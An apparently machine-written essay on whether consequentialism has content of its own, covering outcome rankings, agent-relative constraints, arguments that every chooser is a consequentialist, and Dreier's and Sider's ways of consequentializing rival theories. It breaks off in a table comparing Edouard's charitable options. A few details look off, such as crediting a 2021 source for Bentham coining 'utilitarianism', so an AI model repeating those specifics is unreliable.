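# Can consequentialism be a consistent ethical theory with content of its own?

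## What does consequentialism say, and why is it accused of saying nothing?

Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is. In the standard form, act-consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent has a better outcome. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total happiness or wellbeing they contain. Consequentialism is usually contrasted with deontology, the view that some kinds of act, such as breaking a promise or punishing an innocent person, are wrong in themselves and not merely because of what they lead to. Most critics of consequentialism object to its implications, since it seems to permit terrible acts whenever the results are good enough. Other philosophers suspect that it has no implications at all, because they think any moral theory, including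 deontology, can be restated as a theory about which outcomes are best.

Consequentialist theories existed long before the word "consequentialism". Jeremy Bentham, who coined the word "utilitarianism" according to Women in Parenthesis' *Anscombe on consequentialism* (2021), judged outcomes by the quantity of pleasure and pain in them. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), kept pleasure as the only thing desirable as an end but held that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. In 1903 G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge as good too, and denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. Anscombe (1958) introduced the word "consequentialism" in *Modern Moral Philosophy* and meant it as an insult. Her target was a thesis she found in Henry Sidgwick, that a person is just as responsible for the effects he merely foresees as for those he intends.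 Unlike today's usage, hers excluded Mill and included W. D. Ross, who is best known for holding that an act can be wrong whatever its consequences. *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* (Sandis, 2020) explains that she included Ross because he allowed that a large enough benefit could outweigh any injustice.

### From outcomes to verdicts

An *option* is one of the mutually exclusive acts open to an agent in a situation, and the *menu* is the set of all of them. Philosophers use the word *outcome* in two senses. In the narrow sense, an option's outcome is what the act causes, which can include effects far in the future. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, imagines someone who helps a child with her homework. The child grows up to be President and averts a nuclear war, and as a result an island still exists a thousand years later. In the broad sense, an option's outcome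 is everything that would be the case if the agent took it, including the act itself, its motive and its relation to the past. The broad sense is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts an action among its own consequences. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes the outcome of an act to be an entire possible world, meaning a complete way things might be.

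The two senses can lead to different verdicts. Suppose that keeping a promise and breaking it would have exactly the same effects. On the narrow reading, the outcomes are the same, so a consequentialist cannot call breaking the promise wrong and keeping it right. This is a substantive claim that many people would reject. On the broad reading, the outcomes differ because one includes a broken promise, and a consequentialist can rank that outcome lower. The suspicion that consequentialism is empty comes mostly from the broad reading.

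A *ranking* specifies which outcomes are at least as good as which others, and the part of a consequentialist theory that supplies it is the *theory of the good*. The theory's output is a set of *deontic verdicts*, which are judgements that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. An example from Vallentyne shows how to get from a ranking to verdicts. Three people exist, and the agent has three options. The numbers represent wellbeing, and the last column identifies whoever is worst off.

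| | Jane | Mary | John | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 99 | 33 |
| Option 3 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

A utilitarian ranks the options by their totals. Options 1 and 2 tie at 99, so both are permissible and neither is required, while option 3 is wrong. Vallentyne considers this tie a significant objection to utilitarianism, since option 1 leaves two people with nothing and option 2 treats everyone alike. Someone who shares his worry might rank outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, which makes option 2 required. An ethical egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, so if Jane is the agent, she must take option 3. All three theories permit any option that no alternative outranks, and they disagree only about the ranking.

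This is why consequentialism and utilitarianism are different. Vallentyne divides act utilitarianism into a claim about rightness (an act is permissible if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative) and a claim about value (one state of affairs is at least as good as another if and only if it contains at least as much total wellbeing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a finer division into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A person can drop the claim that only pleasure is good, or the claim that only totals matter, and remain a consequentialist. David Cummiskey writes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that consequentialism as such is not committed to any particular theory of the good. Many familiar objections to utilitarianism are objections to its theory of the good, so consequentialists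 can avoid them by adopting a different one.

### A criterion, not a method

An old complaint against utilitarianism is that nobody could calculate the effects of every act on everyone for all time. Most consequentialists reply that they are offering a *criterion of rightness*, a condition that separates right acts from wrong ones, and not a *decision procedure*, a method for deciding what to do. Sidgwick wrote that the end which supplies the criterion need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers do not work out the forces before each shot. People will usually do more good by following rules of thumb such as not lying and not stealing.

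The consequentialist criterion applies to an act whatever the agent was aiming at. Vallentyne describes a thief who steals a yacht purely to get rich. Unknown to him, the yacht belongs to terrorists who were about to use it to kill thousands. If the theft has the best consequences of anything he could have done, it is permissible by the consequentialist criterion. Cummiskey imagines a gas that would turn everyone into convinced deontologists, who would then do more good than convinced consequentialists. By the same criterion, it would be right to release the gas. Some deontologists object that a moral theory is supposed to guide action. Cummiskey thinks the consequentialist can accept the implication, because the conditions under which a theory is true need not be those under which people ought to believe it.

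### One aim for everybody, or one each

Suppose that Abe, Bert and Carl have each made a promise. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will break theirs. If Abe breaks his, they will keep theirs. Everything else is equal. A consequentialist who counts broken promises as bad in themselves will conclude that Abe ought to break his promise, because one broken promise is less bad than two. Common moral opinion is that he ought not to.

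Common opinion here includes a *constraint*, which prohibits an act of some kind even when it would prevent others from doing more acts of that kind. Adding broken promises to the list of bad things does not capture the constraint, because the consequentialist in the example then gives Abe, Bert, Carl and any passer-by the same aim, that there be as few broken promises as possible. Philosophers call a theory that gives everyone the same aims *agent-neutral*. People who accept the constraint think Abe should aim to keep Abe's promises and Bert should aim to keep Bert's. Their theory is *agent-relative*, because it gives different agents different aims.

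Agents with the same aim often have different things to do, which makes the difference easy to miss. One reader made this point in a comment on a forum essay, Popa (2023), *Is every moral theory inherently consequentialist*. A utilitarian might tell Alice to save the child drowning in front of her and Bob to give money to charity, but both would be serving the same aim, the greatest welfare. If their efforts conflicted, they could agree on a plan. But if each of them ought to put their own family first, Alice and Bob can end up competing for the same resources even though they agree on every question of fact and ethics.

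Some philosophers reserve the name "consequentialism" for agent-neutral theories, which rank outcomes the same way for every agent. Others let the ranking vary from one agent to another, so that Abe may rank an outcome in which he breaks one promise below an outcome in which other people break two. On that wider usage, a consequentialist theory can include even a constraint, and it becomes harder to say what it could not include.

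### Three claims behind the charge

Brown describes a typical argument in which a critic says that convicting an innocent man to avert a riot would have the best consequences but would still be wrong. The consequentialist replies that this assumes a particular theory of the good. If we count the violation of the man's rights as making the outcome worse, the conviction no longer has the best consequences. The consequentialist can reply to other cases in the same way. If this kind of reply always works, Brown observes, then "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" means only "an act is right if and only if it is right". Anscombe had made a related complaint about Mill. She argued that his theory would lack content unless he stipulated which descriptions of an act are relevant, because almost any act that falls under one principle of utility can be redescribed to fall under several.

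Popa argues that consequentialism is empty by asking what purpose a Kantian imperative or an Aristotelian virtue could serve, if not to improve the world in some way. He concludes that the phrase "consequentialist moral theory" is a tautology. This worry is entirely different from Brown's, and it helps to distinguish three claims that often appear together.

One claim is that people who choose always aim at some outcome. Mill opens his argument with it ("All action is for the sake of some end"), and it is plausible if "outcome" has its broad sense, since a person can run merely with the aim of running. But the claim would then be true of everybody, including both the judge who convicts the innocent man and the judge who refuses, so it does not help anyone decide which of them acts rightly. Mill then said it was "natural to suppose" that rules of action must take their character from the ends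 they serve. That may be natural, but it is a further step that needs an argument. Consequentialists also do not need the claim about action, since their criterion applies to the yacht thief.

Popa's own version concerns the purpose of moral theories rather than of acts. When a commenter objected that Kant forbids lying even if the whole world burns as a result, Popa answered that Kant's prohibition seems to rest on a belief that strict truthfulness makes for a more stable society. That belief may explain why some people find the prohibition attractive, but Kant would still forbid a lie that would save the world, and a utilitarian would not. C. D. Broad (1914), in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, supposed that everyone in practice connects rightness in some way with the goodness of consequences. He may well have been right, but a deontologist can agree that consequences matter and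 still hold that other things matter too.

The claim about representation is that any moral theory can be modelled as maximising something. This means finding a ranking on which the top options in any set of alternatives are exactly those the theory permits. Whether such a ranking always exists is a question of logic. Even when one exists, it may not capture the theory's explanation of why acts are right. For example, a believer might think that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God, being perfectly good, wills each of us to produce as much happiness as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to William Paley. Its adherents agree with utilitarians about which acts are right but disagree about what makes them right.

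Consequentialism in ethics is the view that the right acts are those with the top-ranked outcomes, and that they are right *because* of how their outcomes rank. Brown includes only the first claim in his definition, to make things as easy as possible for those who want to count every theory as consequentialist. Others regard the second claim as central to the doctrine. Paley's believer accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Someone who holds that Abe must keep his promise rejects both, at least if the ranking is agent-neutral.

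Proving the claim about representation would somewhat weaken the claim in ethics rather than establish it. If a suitable ranking exists for every moral theory, then saying that right acts are those with top-ranked outcomes rules out no act, and all of consequentialism's content has to come from its explanation of why acts are right. This should worry consequentialists who have an answer to every counterexample.

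### What a theory has to exclude

A theory is *vacuous* if it is compatible with every possible set of deontic verdicts. Particular consequentialist theories are not vacuous. Utilitarianism, for example, excludes the verdict that option 3 in the table is right. Even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has plenty of content, though nearly all of it is absurd. The charge of emptiness is against consequentialism as a whole family of theories, before anyone has specified a theory of the good. Even if each theory in the family excludes many sets of verdicts, every set might still fit some theory in the family. If so, knowing that someone is a consequentialist would tell us nothing about which acts they think are right.

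No single case, however shocking, can settle whether consequentialism says anything. With three options, there are seven possible verdicts that permit at least one, and each verdict follows from some ranking of the options. Such a ranking puts the permissible options equal first and the others below them. Even the verdict that only option 1 is right follows from ranking the options by John's wellbeing alone.

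Consequentialism's exclusions have to come from elsewhere. It may rule out situations in which every option is wrong, because a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes must put at least one option on a finite menu at the top. It may also rule out some combinations of verdicts across menus. Suppose somebody holds that option 1 is right and option 2 wrong when all three options are available, but that option 2 is right and option 1 wrong when option 3 is unavailable. No single ranking can put the outcome of option 1 both above and below that of option 2. To keep both verdicts and one fixed ranking, a consequentialist has to say that the outcomes themselves changed when option 3 became unavailable.

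## If every choice aims at an outcome, is everyone who chooses a consequentialist?

Dana has promised to drive her friend Luis to a hospital appointment on Saturday. On Friday somebody offers her $500 to work that Saturday instead. She turns the work down and drives Luis, and if he asks why, she tells him that she gave her word. Dana does not look like a consequentialist. She didn't estimate how much good each option would do, and she would have driven him even if she had thought the money would do slightly more good. But there is an argument that she is a consequentialist anyway, simply because she made a choice. Its best form is as follows.

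1. Anyone who acts intentionally has some end in acting.
2. An end is a way the world might be, so to act is to try to make the world go that way.
3. An agent who takes one option when she could have taken another prefers the outcome of the option she takes.
4. So anyone who acts is trying to bring about the outcome she prefers among those available.
5. A person who acts on a moral view prefers outcomes in the order in which that view ranks them.
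6. So anyone who acts on a moral view is trying to bring about the outcome that her view ranks highest, which is what consequentialists tell people to do.

The argument uses "outcome" in the broad sense, so Dana cannot answer it by saying that she cares about her promise and not about its effects. A world in which she keeps her promise is also an outcome, and apparently the one she prefers. The forum essay that calls "consequentialist moral theory" a tautology makes the same point. Its author sees moral theories as rival strategies for reaching a shared goal, with deontologists trusting rules, virtue ethicists character and contractualists social contracts.

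### Running in order to run

Suppose Dana thought of accepting the work and paying for a taxi for Luis, but refused because she had promised to take him to the hospital herself. Her end must then include her own act of driving him, since a taxi would also have got him there. Douglas Portmore allows for such ends in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism* with replies to critics. He writes that an agent's aim need have nothing to do with what the act causes, and that someone could run "merely for the sake of bringing it about that one runs". In the same way, Dana drives Luis for the sake of bringing it about that she drives him.

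If ends can be this broad, no act is a counterexample to the second step. A woman who tells the truth while believing that consequences never matter still brings it about that she tells the truth. But then Dana would not have denied anything the step implies about her. She said that she drove Luis because she had promised to, and the translation is that she drove him to make it the case that she drove him as promised.

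In *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, a forum post, the writer imagines a consequentialist trying to help a mountain climber. The consequentialist offers to put the climber on the summit, then offers the feeling of having climbed it, and is at a loss when the climber wants neither. A commenter replied that wanting to climb the mountain "the old fashioned way" is compatible with consequentialism, and that a consequentialist can explain why a lift to the top would not satisfy that wish. Elsewhere in the discussion, the writer granted that other views can be restated in consequentialist terms. A deontologist can restate her commitment to her rules as a wish about how the world should go, which makes her a kind of consequentialist, but a consequentialist can also restate his view as a duty to pursue good consequences, which makes him a kind of deontologist. If both translations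 are available, being able to describe Dana's motive in consequentialist language is no evidence that she is a consequentialist.

Having an end also doesn't determine why an agent thinks her act is right. Another forum post, *Deontology for Consequentialists*, gives the example of a man who refuses to lie because the voices in his head told him not to. His reason is something that happened before the act, so it is not consequentialist on the writer's narrow understanding of consequences. Suppose he adds that the voices will blow up Santa's workshop if he disobeys, and that this would be bad. His reason is now consequentialist, though he is still refusing to tell the same lie. Similarly, Dana might drive Luis because she gave him her word last week, or because she thinks one more kept promise makes the world better. An observer who knew only that she meant to keep her promise could not tell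 which reason she had.

An agent also doesn't have to approve of her own end. If Dana had taken the $500 while believing that she was doing wrong, she would still have chosen the outcome with the money, and so preferred it in the sense that the third step needs, but she would not have ranked it highest morally. The fifth step fails to distinguish preferring an outcome from ranking it highest morally. It also assumes that every moral view includes a ranking of outcomes, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

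Consequentialists themselves usually distinguish an agent's aims from the rightness of her act, as they do with the yacht thief. So nothing we learn about people's aims could show that they all accept the consequentialist criterion of rightness.

### Is everyone selfish too?

Psychological egoism is the view that people always act, in the end, for their own benefit. A well-known argument for it resembles the argument about Dana. The egoist says that Dana drove Luis because she wanted to, and that a person who does what she wants is pleasing herself, so even this was selfish.

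The premise that Dana did what she wanted may well be true, at least if wanting covers whatever moves a person to act. But it establishes only that the desire was hers. To show that she was selfish, the egoist needs a premise about what the desire was for, and Dana seems to have wanted Luis to get the lift she had promised him, at a cost to her of $500. The egoist may answer that she really wanted relief from guilt. That is a factual claim, and it could be false. If somebody offered Dana a pill that would remove the guilt and let her take the work, she might refuse it. An egoist who then replies that refusing was what she wanted, and therefore selfish, has stopped making factual claims about her. If we use "selfish" this way, Dana is selfish for keeping her promise and would have been selfish for breaking it, so we need a new word for the difference between her and a friend who leaves Luis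 stranded.

The argument for universal consequentialism has the same form, with "outcome" in place of "benefit". Dana's preference is *about* an outcome in the broad sense, because everything she could prefer is part of some outcome. It does not follow that the goodness of the outcome was her reason for acting. This argument also has a problem that the egoist's does not, because psychological egoism is a claim about what moves people, whereas consequentialism is a claim about which acts are right. Even if everyone always tried to produce the best outcome, a deontologist could hold that many of them were acting wrongly.

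### A ranking for any choice

The third and fourth steps seem plausible partly because some ranking fits any single choice. If we assign the value 1 to the outcome of the chosen option and 0 to every other outcome, the agent has maximised value. This works whether Dana drives Luis, takes the money or does something senseless, such as setting fire to her car, and it requires no information about her beyond her choice. An even simpler method is to assign 0 to everything. All the outcomes then tie for best, and a consequentialist with that ranking permits whatever anyone does.

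So it is true that Dana's choice is best according to some ranking, and we could have known this before she chose. Somebody might try to get more out of it by taking the ranking *from* the choice, so that the best outcome is by definition the outcome of whichever option the agent takes. Put this definition into the consequentialist criterion:

- an act is right if and only if its outcome is best;
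- an outcome is best if and only if the agent chooses the act that leads to it;
- therefore an act is right if and only if the agent chooses it.

According to this theory, Dana was right to drive Luis, and she would also have been right to leave him behind. A person makes a mistake by falling short of a standard, and she cannot fall short of one that changes to match whatever she does. The theory also cannot help her decide on Friday night, because there is no ranking to consult until she has decided. If she regrets her decision on Sunday, her regret cannot be correct.

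Some theorists infer preferences from choices in roughly this way. Paul Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019), mentions a use of rational choice theory in which preferences merely reflect what people choose and are used to predict what they will do next. This is fine as a method of prediction, but a ranking derived from people's choices cannot justify those choices.

Theories that rank outcomes independently of the choice are different, and they can have unwelcome implications. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley quotes Elizabeth Anderson's account of how someone who maximises expected utility thinks about an election. The chance that one ballot will change the result is negligible, so if voting would inconvenience her or anyone else even slightly, she ought not to vote. Hurley thinks this distorts what citizens have reason to do. Whether or not he is right, the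 theory implies that a dutiful voter should stay at home, so it does not justify whatever she chooses.

It is harder to fit a ranking of outcomes to several choices than to one. Suppose Dana faces similar situations on three Saturdays, each time with only two of three options open: *x*, driving Luis herself; *y*, taking the work and paying for a taxi; and *z*, taking the work and leaving Luis to find his own way. She picks *x* over *y* because she promised to take him in person, *y* over *z* because a taxi is cheap, and *z* over *x* because $500 is a lot to lose. If each pick was strictly better than the option she turned down, her first two choices imply that *x* ranks above *z*, but her third implies the opposite. Of the eight ways to pick one option from each of the three pairs, six match a strict ranking of the three outcomes, and the other two are cycles like Dana's.

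A determined defender can reply in two ways. One is to say that all three outcomes tie, so each of Dana's choices was permissible, but this works only if she does not also think that the option she turned down each time was wrong. The other is to say that driving Luis when the alternative was a taxi is a different outcome from driving him when the alternative was to abandon him. How widely such replies can be used depends on a theory's verdicts across all menus, but somebody has to make and defend them, which is unnecessary for a single choice.

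### The standard story of action

Many careful philosophers have accepted the second step of the argument from choice, which suggests that the argument is more than a play on words. They hold the *teleological conception of action*, the view that every intentional act aims to bring about some state of affairs. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1970 that to act or to refrain simply is "to promote or to prevent things".

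Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, traces the appeal of this conception to the standard story of action, which has been the default theory since Donald Davidson and Carl Hempel set it out in the 1960s. Wittgenstein asked how raising my arm differs from my arm merely going up. The bodily movements can be exactly alike, but on the standard story, when I raise my arm, a desire and a belief of mine cause the movement and supply my reason for it. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the room to be lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it.

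Hurley finds three commitments in the usual version of the story:

1. The agent's desires and beliefs rationalise her intentional actions, meaning that they supply the reasons for which she acts.
2. These desires and beliefs are propositional attitudes, which we can express with a "that" clause (she desires *that* the room be lit).
3. The objects of these attitudes are states of affairs.

On this picture, beliefs and desires have the same kind of object and differ only in direction of fit, since beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires move us to make the world match them. But if every reason for acting comes from a desire that some state of affairs obtain, then all reasons for acting are reasons to bring about states of affairs. Good reasons will presumably be reasons to bring about good states of affairs, and the best reasons will favour the best ones. Hurley thinks this leaves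 no room for the reasons to which Kantians and virtue ethicists appeal, and so creates a strong presumption in favour of consequentialism in ethics, though it does not strictly entail it. On his account, the theory of action is therefore not the neutral ground for moral argument that it was supposed to be.

Dana's reason seems to be that she owes it to Luis to keep her word. A defender of the standard story will say that, strictly speaking, she desires a state of affairs in which she keeps her promise, and she drives him in order to bring it about. Nagel called acts like hers a "degenerate case" of promotion. The act is both the state of affairs that the agent promotes and her means of promoting it.

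### Two senses of "bringing about"

Hurley thinks that this treatment of Dana's act depends on an ambiguity in "bring about". In what he calls the *deflationary* sense, to do anything is to bring it about that one does it. When Dana drives Luis, she makes the drive happen and makes it true that she drove him. This holds for every completed act, whatever the agent's reasons. In the *rationalising* sense, an agent brings about a state of affairs only if promoting it is her primary reason for acting. Someone who donates to famine relief to reduce a famine brings about a reduction in this sense. She also brings it about, in the deflationary sense, that she donates.

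It is easy to confuse the deflationary sense with the rationalising one. When Dana keeps her promise, she brings it about that she keeps it, which is a fact about what becomes true when she acts. Saying that she aimed to bring this about may sound like a rephrasing, but it is a claim about why she acts. The second step of the argument from choice is undeniable only in the deflationary sense, and the conclusion needs the rationalising one. Hurley points out that if the deflationary sense were enough to make a theory consequentialist, a Kantian theory on which only persons and wills have fundamental value would be consequentialist too.

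The defender might insist that Dana is promoting something, if only in Nagel's degenerate way. Hurley raises several difficulties for this reply. It requires two acts, keeping the promise and bringing it about that she keeps it, where common sense finds only one. It also seems to reverse the order of explanation. If it is good that Dana keeps her promise, that is presumably because she has good reason to keep it.

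Another problem concerns means. If Dana wants a certain event to occur, she should be open to any effective way of producing it. If she expects her resolve to weaken on Saturday morning, hypnosis might be more reliable. The natural reply is that the valuable event is Dana's keeping her promise *for the right reasons*, which hypnosis would prevent. Hurley answers that the right reasons are things like respect for Luis, and that if Dana acts on those, her reason is no longer to promote an event.

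Hurley, in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, also compares doing something myself with getting someone else to do it. If I want Sue to go to a meeting, I can bring this about by calling in a favour, giving her an order or paying her. On the view he attacks, my reasons for going myself have the same structure as my reasons for getting Sue to go, as though I were one more person whose attendance I had to arrange. Dana might pay her brother to keep *his* promises, but she does not relate to her own promises in this way.

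A philosopher can accept all this and still keep part of the standard story. Hurley borrows a distinction from Talbot Brewer between two views of desire. *Strong propositionalism* holds that what a person really desires is always that some proposition be true. *Weak propositionalism* claims only that for any desire there is a proposition whose truth is necessary and sufficient for the person to get what she desires. Dana's desire to keep her promise fits the weak view, because it is satisfied exactly when it is true that she keeps it, but the object of her desire can still be an act. A philosopher can therefore keep the first two commitments of the standard story and drop the third, and the theory of action then no longer leads to consequentialism.

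The difficulty about means is less damaging to consequentialism than it looks, because a consequentialist can say that the best outcome is one in which Dana thinks about Luis and not about outcomes. But this reply gives up the claim that everyone who acts is aiming at the best outcome, which was the only basis for calling Dana a consequentialist. Hurley's distinction therefore defeats the argument from choice without refuting consequentialism, and in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He has other reasons for rejecting consequentialism. *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026) remarks that he treats its unacceptability as a fixed point and tries to explain away its abstract appeal.

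### From reasons to want to reasons to act

Portmore's case for consequentialism begins close to the argument from choice. In *The teleological conception of practical reasons*, he observes that whenever we choose what to do, we also choose which of several possible worlds to make actual, and that when we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way. He thinks it is "only natural" to suppose that what we have most reason to do depends on which of those worlds we have most reason to want.

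Hurley objected that facts about the aims of action do not support this conclusion without further argument. Portmore fully agreed, and explained that he had made the remark about aims to suggest why his view might attract people, not as an argument for it. He is not sure there is an important difference between desiring to run now and desiring that one runs now. There may be a difference when the run is later, since a desire *that* I run this evening could lead me to hire a trainer this morning who will force me to, and perhaps a mere desire to run could not. But he thinks his view does not depend on the answer. It requires only that if Dana drives Luis, the actual world will be one in which she drives him, and Hurley accepts that.

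Portmore defends a *teleological conception of reasons*, on which an agent has more reason to do one thing than another if and only if, *and because*, she has more reason to desire the world that would result from doing it. He combines this with the claim that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires of them. Together, these claims imply a form of act-consequentialism that ranks outcomes by the agent's reasons for desiring them.

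This theory avoids the triviality of ranking outcomes by choice, because what Dana has reason to want can differ from what she wants and from what she chooses. If she takes the $500 when she had most reason to want the world in which she keeps her word, she has made a mistake. But Portmore admits that we cannot use his theory to work out what anyone should do until we know what people have reason to desire. He has no general account of that, because he doubts there is one.

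Portmore's argument for the conception has two stages. He first argues that an agent has more reason to do one thing than another exactly when she has more reason to desire the world in which she does it. According to Portmore, Hurley doesn't object to this stage. Portmore then argues that the best explanation of this correlation is that reasons for desiring worlds give rise to reasons for acting. Hurley rejects this second stage, and an obvious rival explanation is that reasons for acting give rise to reasons for desiring worlds. Perhaps Dana has reason to want a world in which she keeps her promise to Luis only because she has reason to keep it, having given him her word. The correlation would still hold, but the ranking of worlds would result from what she ought to do, so it could not be what makes driving Luis right.

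## How can a rival theory be rewritten as a form of consequentialism?

A deontologist thinks that Dana must drive Luis to the hospital because she promised to. To reach the same verdict, a consequentialist needs only a ranking that puts the outcome of driving Luis first. He does not have to show that Dana was aiming at a good outcome. James Dreier's 1993 recipe for finding such rankings, which Brown quotes, is to take whichever features of an act the rival theory treats as relevant "and build them into the consequences". For Dana the recipe has three steps.

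1. Find what the theory treats as making acts wrong. Here it is the fact that an act breaks a promise.
2. Count this as a feature of the outcome. If Dana takes the work, the outcome is one in which she breaks a promise.
3. Rank outcomes with that feature lower, by enough to match the rival theory's verdicts.

Philosophers call this *consequentializing* a theory. Brown defines it in terms of a theory's *deontic output*, which is the set of all propositions about right and wrong acts that the theory entails. Two theories are *deontically equivalent* if they have the same output. Let M be the rival theory, and let C be the claim that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. To consequentialize M is to find a theory of the good, G, such that C and G together are deontically equivalent to M. The combination of C and G is M's *counterpart theory*.

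A counterpart theory gives the same verdicts as the original theory but explains them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a believer who thinks that lying is wrong because God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. In the counterpart theory, one outcome ranks above another if and only if the agent keeps the commandments in the first and violates them in the second. Lying is still wrong, but now because its outcome ranks below that of an honest alternative, and God's will is no longer part of the explanation.

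### The price of a broken promise

The second step relies on the broad sense of "outcome", because breaking the promise is not an effect of Dana's act. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist tried to use only causal consequences. According to Baumann's *Going Algorithmic*, Oldenquist treated a lie as a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and the speaking as a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. Atwell objected that this misdescribes acts. Writing answers on cards and looking at them during an exam may amount to cheating, but the cheating is not identical to any of those events or to their sequence. Dreier later addressed this problem by calling the fact that someone has lied a *constitutive* consequence of lying rather than a causal one.

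The third step is to give the broken promise a weight. Suppose driving Luis would produce 10 units of wellbeing in total and taking the work would produce 12. A utilitarian would tell Dana to work. If we subtract 5 units for a broken promise, working falls to 7 and Dana must drive. The size of the penalty depends on the theory we are copying. To copy a deontologist who allows people to break this kind of promise only for gains of more than 50 units, we need a penalty of 50.

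No finite penalty can represent an absolute prohibition, because a large enough gain would outweigh it. Dreier therefore gives broken promises *lexical priority* over wellbeing, which means we first compare outcomes by how many broken promises they contain, and consider wellbeing only if the numbers are equal. Some philosophers speak instead of infinite negative value. This is cruder, at least with ordinary arithmetic, because two infinite losses add up to no more than one, and adding 10 units of wellbeing leaves either total unchanged.

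### Why Abe needs his own ranking

The recipe so far gives the wrong verdict about Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. It treats two broken promises as worse than one, however bad each one is, so it implies that Abe should break his.

We can't fix this by giving Abe's broken promise a larger penalty. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the penalties for a broken promise by Abe, Bert and Carl. For Abe to be required to keep his promise, *a* must be greater than *b* + *c*. But the constraint applies to Bert too. If Bert could stop Abe and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own, he would also be required to keep it, so *b* must be greater than *a* + *c*. It follows that *a* is greater than *a* + 2*c*, which is possible only if *c* is negative, meaning that the world is better when Carl breaks his promises.

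Consequentializers respond by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Suppose each person's ranking subtracts 3 points for each promise that person breaks and 1 point for each promise someone else breaks.

| Outcome | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking | Carl's ranking | A passer-by's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −4 | −4 | −2 |

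If an act is right when no alternative ranks higher in the agent's own ranking, Abe must keep his promise, even though everyone else ranks the outcome in which he breaks it higher. Amartya Sen defended rankings of this kind in the early 1980s. Abe's ranking is supposed to represent how good outcomes are *relative to* him. This differs from how good they are *for* him, since keeping his promise might make him miserable. Philosophers disagree about whether "good relative to" someone means anything.

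To match what many deontologists believe, Abe's ranking must also change over time. Suppose he will break two promises next week unless he breaks one today. His ranking gives −3 for breaking one and −6 for breaking two, so he should break one today. Many deontologists would forbid that too. To copy their verdict, his ranking today must count a promise he breaks today as much worse than one he breaks next week. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks a deontologist could reasonably find such a theory of value hard to believe, because it makes otherwise similar acts differ enormously in value depending on who does them and when.

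### Permissions and double rankings

Common morality also permits people to give their own interests more or less weight than other people's. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have one aspirin. Utilitarianism requires you to take the aspirin, because that relieves more pain. Most people think you may take it or give it to the stranger.

With a single complete ranking, two acts can both be permissible only if their outcomes tie. But a tie can't represent the permission we wanted to copy. If taking the aspirin and giving it away were exactly tied, a very slightly worse headache for the stranger would break the tie, and you would be required to give the aspirin away. Under the rival theory, you would still be permitted to take it.

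Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, solved this problem by using two rankings. According to his *self/other utilitarianism*, one act outranks another if and only if it produces both

- more wellbeing in total, and
- more wellbeing for people other than the agent.

An act is permissible if and only if no alternative outranks it. Suppose that relieving your headache is worth 5 units and relieving a stranger's is worth 1. Taking the aspirin yourself produces a total of 5, none of it for others. Giving it to the stranger produces a total of 1, all of it for others. Taking it has the higher total and giving it away does more for others, so neither act outranks the other and both are permissible.

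In one of Sider's own examples, Gallant stays at home even though going to the movies would give him 5 units of pleasure. This may be foolish, but it does not seem wrong, and the rule permits it because going would produce nothing extra for anyone else. In another example, Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use, and he tears it up out of spite. The same 5 units of pleasure are at stake, but they would go to someone other than the agent. Giving Gallant the ticket therefore outranks tearing it up, so Goofus acts wrongly.

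A simpler theory would count only the wellbeing of others. Sider rejects it because it would require him to suffer great pain (−20) to spare someone else an inconvenience (−1). His own rule permits that sacrifice but doesn't require it.

But the rule does not let people favour themselves when this lowers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain. Two strangers have equally bad pain and need only one tablet each. Giving the tablets away is better in total and better for others, so Sider's rule requires it. *Schefflerian utilitarianism*, named after Samuel Scheffler, keeps Sider's second test but replaces the plain total in the first with an adjusted total, in which the agent's own wellbeing counts ten times as much as anyone else's. If relief for one person is worth 1 unit, the adjusted total is 10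 for keeping the tablets and 2 for giving them away. Giving them away is still better for others, so neither act is better on both tests, and both are permissible.

Portmore's handbook chapter *Consequentialism* gives an example with four options. Edouard has $3,000 of disposable income each month, and he gives $1,000 of it to charity in act 1 and all of it in act 4. The wellbeing numbers are Portmore's, and the last three columns compare the three theories' verdicts.

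| | Edouard | Others | Total | Adjusted total | Utilitarianism | Sider's rule | Schefflerian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 80 | wrong | wrong | permitted |
| Act 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Act 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 25 | wrong | wrong | permitted |
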